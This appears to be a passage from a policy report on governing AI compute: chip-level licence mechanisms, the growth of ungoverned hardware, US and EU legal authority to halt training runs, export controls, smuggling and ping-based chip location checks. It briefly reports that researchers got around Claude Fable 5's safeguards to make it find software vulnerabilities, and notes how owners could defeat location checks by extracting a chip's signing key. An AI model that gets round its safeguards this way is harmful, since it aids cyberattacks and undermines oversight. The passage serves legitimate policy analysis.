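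Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on verification. They expect that, until research advances substantially, owners could get around both security features on chips and monitoring devices attached to the chips. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but those answers still had to be built and tested, and the paper had not been through formal peer review.

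The earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for wide deployment, is from CNAS in January 2024. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* tentatively shortens the CNAS timelines for the most secure mechanisms by about a year. It also explains that the estimate depends on the adversary, since firmware that uses existing security features could be ready within months but would offer only weak protection.

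These estimates start when chip firms commit to the work. If the firms began in January 2027, the CNAS figures would put wide deployment between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can require such mechanisms because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few allied countries. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, even the fastest schedule would finish slightly too late. Shortening the schedule by a year would help only if development went quickly.

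### Chips without the limit

Even a perfect mechanism cannot restrict ungoverned chips. Their share of the world's computing power will fall as new chips arrive, and it will fall faster if the total grows faster.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months as of October 2026. If sales continue to grow at a steady rate, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate. In 2025 it grew faster, and roughly tripled, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere. If the total doubles every nine months, every new chip carries the limit, and nobody retires the old ones, the governed share after $t$ months is

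$$1 - 2^{-t/9}$$

The table also shows what would happen if a tenth of the new computing power came without the limit.

| Months after the limit is introduced | Governed share if all new chips have it | Governed share if 90% of new computing power has it | Ungoverned computing power in the 90% case, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 45% | 1.1 times |
| 18 | 75% | 68% | 1.3 times |
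| 36 | 94% | 84% | 2.5 times |
| 48 | 98% | 88% | 4.9 times |

A government could therefore report that 84% of the world's computing power was under control after three years, while the amount available to a resisting owner had more than doubled. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant. Slower growth would leave fewer ungoverned chips when the limit took effect, but their share of the total would take longer to fall.

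The absolute amount matters more than the share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world had computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. If that doubled every nine months, it would equal about 150 million H100s by mid-2028, the earliest that development could finish if work began in January 2027. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need less than 0.01% of that.

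Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips may stop being useful for frontier development within about four years, but a limit fixed at $10^{25}$ FLOP stays the same as the frontier advances. Old chips that can reach it in 29 days today will still be able to do so in four years if they still work, and better algorithms may by then produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. O'Gara and colleagues assume that chips last around three years, but an owner who can't buy replacements has a strong incentive to make them last longer.

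Some controls could apply to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power or other physical signals. Inspectors could attach both to existing machines. Both would mainly help verify what the chips were doing, and inspectors would have to know where the chips were and get permission to install the equipment.

A limit that covered only one manufacturer would also miss much of the new hardware. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, enough for 200 clusters like the one in the example. The United States could require American companies to add the mechanism to all their accelerators, but China would have to agree before Huawei's chips carried it.

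An owner with access to a large site running Huawei's chips wouldn't have to break the limit on anyone else's. Huawei's output of accelerators would be the best measure of how much this matters, but public estimates are clearer for its data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in November 2026 that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. That may still be plenty for one dangerous run. It would exceed the capacity of 10,000 H100s if Colossus 2 had the equivalent of more than about 143,000, and O'Gara and colleagues described data centres for hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025.

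## Finding legal authority to block computations at home

No American statute clearly allows an official to stop a company from running an otherwise lawful computation on chips it owns and operates in the United States. Several laws come close, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them to take two AI models offline. But that order went to the models' developer and concerned exports, and the company described here isn't exporting anything.

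A hardware block would involve four separate legal acts:

1. requiring chip makers to build in the mechanism
2. requiring owners to keep it and leave it intact
3. refusing permission in a particular case
4. ordering an emergency stop

A government may have authority for one of these but not the others. The US Commerce Department, for example, can already refuse an export licence, but that power doesn't let it decide which circuits Nvidia puts in a chip for a buyer in Ohio.

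### What four federal statutes reach

**The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA)** mainly governs what leaves the country. In the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), "export" includes sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The Act also covers "in-country transfers", defined as changes of use or user only within a foreign country. An owner who trains a model in Ohio with American staff does none of these things.

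Two other parts of ECRA come closer. Commerce can attach conditions to export licences, so it could presumably require exported accelerators to have a licence mechanism. A manufacturer might then put the mechanism in every chip to avoid making two versions, but domestic buyers would not have to use it. ECRA also requires Americans, wherever they are, to get a licence for activities that may support the development of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Just Security, Commerce can tell a company about such a requirement privately. The requirement could apply if officials had evidence that a training run was meant to help design a biological weapon, but the size of the run alone would not be enough.

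The Act's timetable is also too slow. Congress's stated aim is for Commerce to process licence applications within 30 days, but the run in the example finishes in 29 days.

**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)** is worded more broadly. Once the President has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may "prevent or prohibit" the "use" of property, according to the text on Justia. But a foreign country or one of its nationals must have an interest in that property. A cluster partly owned by a foreign investor might qualify, but one that an American company owns outright probably wouldn't, even if its chips were made in Taiwan. The President can demand records under oath to find out whether such an interest exists, according to the version on GovInfo.

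**The Defense Production Act of 1950** covers domestic industry, even without a foreign connection. The President can use it to require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. The former US order that required reporting of large training runs relied on the Act's separate power to gather information.

A President could try to use the priorities power to order so much defence computing from the owner that no chips were left for the dangerous run. The government would have to pay for the work, and a court might ask whether the government needed it. The allocation power might support a more direct order, but Congress wrote that power to direct scarce resources towards defence, not to forbid dangerous uses. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to lapse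 in 1953. Most of the remaining powers have expiry dates too, so an official would need to check that they were still in force.

**Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934** lets the President close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. This power probably covers a data centre's outside connections. Cutting them would stop the chips from serving distant users, but a training run could continue over the cables inside the building. The government could argue that those cables are communication facilities too, though this would stretch a law written for telephones and telegraphs. Another power applies in lesser emergencies, but it covers only radio stations and certain devices that could aid navigation.

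### Laws that Congress has passed for other technologies

A federal appeals court has already struck down a hardware restriction that Congress had not authorised. In 2003, the Federal Communications Commission ordered manufacturers to make digital televisions recognise a "broadcast flag", a signal that limited copying. The court ruled in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) that Congress had given the agency no power over what a television did after receiving a broadcast. A rule on what an accelerator may do after its sale would face a similar objection if Congress had not specifically authorised it.

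Congress could pass a specific law, and it has done so for each of the four acts in other fields.

| Legal act | Nearest power over chips today | Law of this kind in another field | Process under that law | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in a mechanism | Conditions on export licences | Clean Air Act: new cars need emission controls | Public rulemaking | Manufacturers and others the rule affects |
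| Keep it intact | Conditions on export licences | Clean Air Act: nobody may disable those controls | Penalty proceedings | The person accused |
| Refuse permission | Refusal of an export licence | Atomic Energy Act: reactors need an operating licence | A hearing on request | The applicant and others whose interests are at stake |
| Emergency stop | IEEPA, if there is a foreign interest | Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act: inspectors halt mining that poses an imminent danger | Order first, hearing afterwards | The mine's operator |

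The Clean Air Act is the most useful model for the first two acts because it binds both the manufacturer and anyone who later tampers with the car. A law that bound only chip makers would let a domestic owner remove the mechanism.

Firmware licensing might also require the government to compel a manufacturer to write an update for chips it has already sold. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the 2016 dispute over whether the FBI could make Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the question remained open.

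### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

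According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter the company received from the Commerce Department on 12 June required it to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

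The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds as the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation against diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named China and Russia among those countries.

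Both grounds have weaknesses:

- **Access may not be an export.** Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the government treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code.
- **The order was broader than the stated risk.** The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere.
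- **Commerce may have skipped a step.** The U.S. Code applies the interim controls to technologies that an interagency process has identified, and says that this process must include public notice and comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked whether Commerce had complied. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

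Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government's position. He finds the legal framework "facially plausible" and thinks some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. But he doubts that remote use is an export, and notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because it considered existing law inadequate.

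Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the suspension at 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and more staff for joint testing. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. However, no statute gives Commerce a general power to approve AI models for domestic use.

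Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit, before any court had ruled on the order, so the legal question may remain unanswered.

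The suspension shows that a government can make a model unavailable worldwide within hours when one cooperative company runs it. The government did this without any power over the hardware. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and nothing prevented its chips from doing other work. If somebody else had held a copy of the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped it from running. Anthropic also obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it, whereas the owner in the example has refused.

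A request may sometimes be enough. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The 2 June executive order on AI had set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing models before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company didn't volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

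### Constitutional limits

A President who wanted to require operating licences without a new law would probably have to rely on an existing statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic and political importance. A court might find that the statute does not grant the power to require licences. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the President's use of IEEPA to impose tariffs, holding that the power to "regulate … importation" did not include them (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

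Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Three others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the argument that emergency and foreign-affairs powers are exempt from the doctrine. A nationwide licensing system based on the Defense Production Act's word "allocate" could fail under either approach. An IEEPA order against a single foreign-owned cluster would be safer, because that statute expressly mentions prohibiting the use of property.

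The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. This affects the cost of a block more than its legality, since an owner who wins in court normally gets money, not permission to run the blocked computation. If each of the 10,000 chips were worth $30,000, permanently disabling them could lead to a $300 million claim.

A temporary halt is less likely to count as a taking than a permanent one. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking and that courts should weigh the circumstances. Owners of equipment may also have less protection than owners of land. The Court suggested in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that people who own goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless.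 But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, in that case raisins. A remote block falls between these cases because the owner keeps the chips but can't use them.

A mechanism built into a new chip raises fewer legal difficulties, since buyers can factor it into the price they pay. Retrofitting chips already in use would give their owners a stronger legal claim and more reason to sue.

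**Due process.** The government normally has to give owners notice and a hearing before it deprives them of property, but it can act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate stop orders under the federal surface mining law, partly because operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The law gave officials five days to answer a request for temporary relief. A similar rule would suit an emergency stop on a training run, provided the owner could restart from saved progress if the officials were wrong.

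A company has a right to respond even when the government keeps some evidence secret. In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site. A federal appeals court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic complained that the Fable letter, by contrast, gave no specific details of the security concern.

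ECRA would be a poor model for appeals because the U.S. Code exempts decisions under it from the usual federal procedures for making rules and for judicial review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets a company appeal an administrative action, and the company can still argue in court that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the statute. But a judge wouldn't necessarily examine whether the officials had good reasons for the order.

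With a dead man's switch, ignoring a renewal request has the same effect as refusing it, which is a problem most licensing laws don't have. A law would have to let the owner appeal against silence as if it were a refusal, or extend the old licence until there is a decision. Extending the licence would let a dangerous run continue during a delay, so it might be suitable only for small clusters.

**Speech.** The argument that computing is protected speech usually starts from two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its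 rules before any rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Both men wanted to publish code that people could read. Neither case established a right to run a program, and a training run communicates nothing while it is under way. A FLOP limit also applies regardless of the model's subject matter. Courts have often upheld rules that affect speech only incidentally. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), for example, the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises.

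Opponents can reply that people increasingly need computing power to produce speech, much as newspapers need ink. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), though partly because the tax singled out the press. The argument becomes much stronger if officials refuse a licence because of what a model might say, or if the law gives them no standards for deciding. Whether a model's output is speech is uncertain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

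A FLOP threshold with written standards and a quick appeal would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge, while a general power to block "dangerous models" might not. This is awkward for designers, because the threshold is easier to defend in court but is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is.

### State laws that protect computing and laws that restrict it

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts use similar language for limits on fundamental rights, and the standard is difficult to meet. A state rule requiring permission to run computations on any accelerator in Montana would probably fail it, since most owners pose no danger. A rule for a few very large clusters would have a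 better chance.

The Act can't block a valid federal law, which takes priority over state law. It also protects computing only for lawful purposes, so a state could still enforce an ordinary criminal law against someone who used computers to commit fraud. In 2025, legislators in New Hampshire proposed a similar constitutional amendment, and legislators in Ohio introduced a similar bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators, has published its own version.

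California came close to passing a law in the other direction. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability, before training began, to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill applied only to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered the $10^{25}$ FLOP run in the example.

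A less famous part of the bill came closer to control over hardware. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or run models. The operator would have controlled the shutdown, and the bill didn't require anything in the chips. The requirement would therefore have helped against a dangerous customer, but not against a cluster owner training its own model.

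Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires safety plans and incident reports but has no shutdown duty.

Texas Senate Bill 6 of 2025 requires new data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets someone other than the owner disconnect them remotely when the grid is short of power. The 10,000-chip cluster would need only about ten megawatts, well below that threshold, and the law concerns power shortages, not dangerous computing. It still shows that a legislature can make large computing sites let outsiders disconnect them if the reason is familiar enough.

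### European powers over models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more explicit authority over AI models than any American agency has. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the provider, which may offer commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers became available on 2 August 2026. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

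This power applies to products on the market. The Act covers the company that provides a model, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before the model goes on sale or into service. A company that trained a model on its own chips and kept it private could therefore fall outside the Commission's power to restrict the market, even if the training run exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the company sold the model, a withdrawal would require it to stop supplying customers in the EU, but its chips would still work and could train a replacement.

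European law on hardware is currently an obstacle to a block. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, requires makers of digital products to protect the availability of essential functions, including against attacks meant to disrupt them. A chip that stopped whenever it lost contact with a licensing service would be hard to reconcile with that duty. EU legislators would probably have to write an exception to it as well as a new power to block computations.

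### Who could stop the domestic run

In the United States, the government's legal authority to block a run depends on facts about the owner that have little to do with how dangerous the run is. The timings below are estimates.

| Official | Power | How soon | Would the run stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Require an export licence | The same day | No, though the model could not lawfully go abroad |
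| President | IEEPA | The same day, after declaring an emergency | Yes, if there is a foreign interest in the chips and the owner obeys |
| President | Defense Production Act | Days | Perhaps, if defence work displaces it |
| President | Section 706 | The same day, after proclaiming a war or the threat of one | Probably not |
| Attorney General | Ask a federal court for an order | Hours to days | Yes, if the run appears to break a specific law |

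The most ordinary option, and probably the best, is for the Attorney General to ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can issue without first hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good reason. If the owner disobeys, marshals can enforce it. But the government must show that the owner is probably breaking a law, and no federal law forbids a training run merely because it is large. One statute allows injunctions against preparing to develop biological weapons, so evidence of that purpose would give the government grounds for an order.

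A President could also, without statutory authority, order the owner to stop the run and let the courts decide whether the order was lawful. Harry Truman did something similar in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did so after eight, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The cluster's owner might also win, so an official who wants a lawful power should not rely on such an order, though the run could stay paused while the courts considered the case.

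Congress could settle most of the uncertainty with a short statute that named the responsible official, set a threshold, allowed an immediate stop and guaranteed a hearing within days. The statute would not need to mention hardware, because marshals can enforce an order at a known address. Courts would still have to decide how much the government owed owners for wrongly keeping their chips idle, and whether a judge could examine the secret evidence behind a refusal.

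## Applying limits to chips in other countries

American marshals can't enforce a court order at a data centre in Malaysia. US export law still applies to American AI chips there, because it covers a chip even after its sale. But the law relies on the threat of penalties and gives officials no way to stop a chip from running.

### How export law follows a chip

A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Like an in-country transfer, it can require a US licence even if everyone involved is foreign. The Malaysian data centre would need a licence to ship its advanced chips to China or to transfer them to a Chinese company within Malaysia.

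The Commerce Department can attach conditions to these licences. A rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, sets several. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the country. The final recipient must screen its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. Officials can ask for the laboratory's report while the chips are still in the United States, but the screening takes place in China over the following years and depends on the recipient to carry it out.

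If the recipient breaks the condition, Commerce can fine it, refuse future licences, or add it to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people who need a licence to receive American items. A company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips has good reason to obey. But the owner in the earlier example needs 10,000 chips for only 29 days, and might accept losing future purchases.

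### Evidence of smuggling

Court cases provide the strongest evidence that chips are exported illegally. In October 2025, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to offences involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they had illegally exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, roughly half the number in the example cluster.

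Estimates of the total are much less certain. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest estimate would equal the number of chips in the cluster, although smugglers presumably divided them among many buyers.

The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Those imports may have been lawful, but if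 the records are accurate, Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not prevent the company from getting its chips.

In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion of controlled American products "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had. Even if this is true, the diversion could still matter, because one dangerous training run needs so few chips.

### Locating a chip, refusing access to it and disabling it

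Suppose the Malaysian data centre lawfully buys 10,000 chips. It could later ship them to China, rent them to a Chinese company over the internet, or use them to train a forbidden model of its own. A location check could reveal the shipment, and a ban on remote access would make the rental illegal. Neither would affect the data centre's own training run. Without Malaysia's help, the United States could stop that run only by disabling the chips.

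| Measure | What it does | Who has to cooperate | Does the chip stop? | US legal status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a chip | Shows whether it is still where it should be | The owner, who must answer signals or admit inspectors | No | Congress close to passing a requirement |
| Refusing remote access | Keeps certain customers from using it over a network | The data centre's operator | No, the operator can serve other customers | Commerce rule in force since 19 November |
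| Disabling a chip | Prevents all computing, or a forbidden kind | Nobody, if the mechanism resists tampering | Yes | No requirement, and no published bill |

### How a location check works

In a ping-based check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a key stored inside the hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply takes $t$ seconds to arrive, the distance $d$ satisfies

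$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must therefore have come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther from a landmark, but can't make it seem closer unless they extract its signing key. They could then put the key in another device near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. The measurement is also coarse. A radius of 1,500 kilometres around Singapore takes in all or part of several countries, so locating a chip within it could show that the chip wasn't in Hong Kong, but not which building it was in.

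The owner can also disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. Under a location rule, this gives officials a reason to send an inspector, but the chip keeps working. If the chip needed a fresh location report to renew an operating licence, it would eventually stop working. The two systems could use very similar equipment, which partly explains why foreign governments are suspicious of location checks.

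### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November 2026 the Senate's annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

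On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, and Congress had not passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

The latest public text is an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) on 28 June. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little from earlier drafts, but details could still differ in the final version.

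As introduced, the bill covered advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, in categories that export rules already control. The June text applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers such a product abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad until someone re-exports or transfers them.

**Permitted mechanisms.** The Act doesn't prescribe one technology. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee lists regular on-site audits, ping-based location checks, and certification by an American company that it still controls all its chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that under the version the committee approved in March 2026, Commerce would choose among such options, and one could be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sensible practical objection that the text calls for "periodic"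 audits, and owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Infobae reports that the ping-based option would be the hardest to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that it would also be the cheapest.

Commerce would have up to one year after the Act became law to impose the requirement. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. If the world's AI computing power doubles every nine months, as assumed earlier, more would be added during that year than existed at the start.

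**Reporting.** An August 2025 version, also from the House Rules Committee (2025), gives export licence holders a duty to notify. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this as requiring chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

The Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would also have ordered officials to study further mechanisms, including ways to modify how illegally acquired chips function. That would have covered disabling the chips, but only as a subject for research. According to Infobae, the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

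### The industry's objections to tracking

Chip companies first argued that tracking wouldn't work. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to former staff members quoted in a Semafor article relayed by Freedom Bunker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

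Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, gave a different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. He said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it.

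Nvidia's own products are better evidence than this private remark. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could help combat smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the company will visit customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Those chips are a small part of the world's stock, but they show that the manufacturer can collect location data from willing customers, though not that the tool would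 work against an owner who tampered with it.

The industry's economic objection is harder to test. Executives and trade groups say that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and leave more of the market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The bill's sponsors instead expect better security to allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, according to the version introduced in the Senate, published by the US Congress. Buyers who would otherwise receive no chips may accept tracking, but it offers nothing to those who can already get chips without it. The sponsors' argument therefore depends on whether Commerce relaxes other restrictions.

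### Refusing remote access

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. The US Commerce Department tried to stop such rentals with an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applied during the 60-day public comment period.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in certain countries. These are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Businesses that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

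The licence requirement can also apply after the sale. If the Malaysian data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rented them to a Chinese company, the data centre itself would need an American licence. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that miss the deadline face restrictions on future purchases.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it processes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total includes linked data centres that share resources or workloads. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. At the speed in the earlier example,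 750 chips would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{750 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or almost 13 months to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. A customer could instead rent 750 chips from each of 14 data centres and finish in about a month. The rule would count those centres together if they shared one training run, but each operator would have to know about the others.

The rule also covers some attempts to use a middleman. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence may be needed if someone else rents the chips and supplies the resulting model to a restricted company. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks depend on records and honest answers, and nothing in the chip verifies who is using it.

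Commerce's legal authority for the rule is uncertain. The government's advisory opinions had treated remote use as outside export controls, but the bureau now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

That claim fits poorly with the bureau's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control. Commerce would hardly need the bill if it already had that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the new rule appears to regulate a service provided by foreigners, as well as the export of a chip. A foreign data centre could cite the bureau's support for the bill to argue in court that the rule exceeds the statute.

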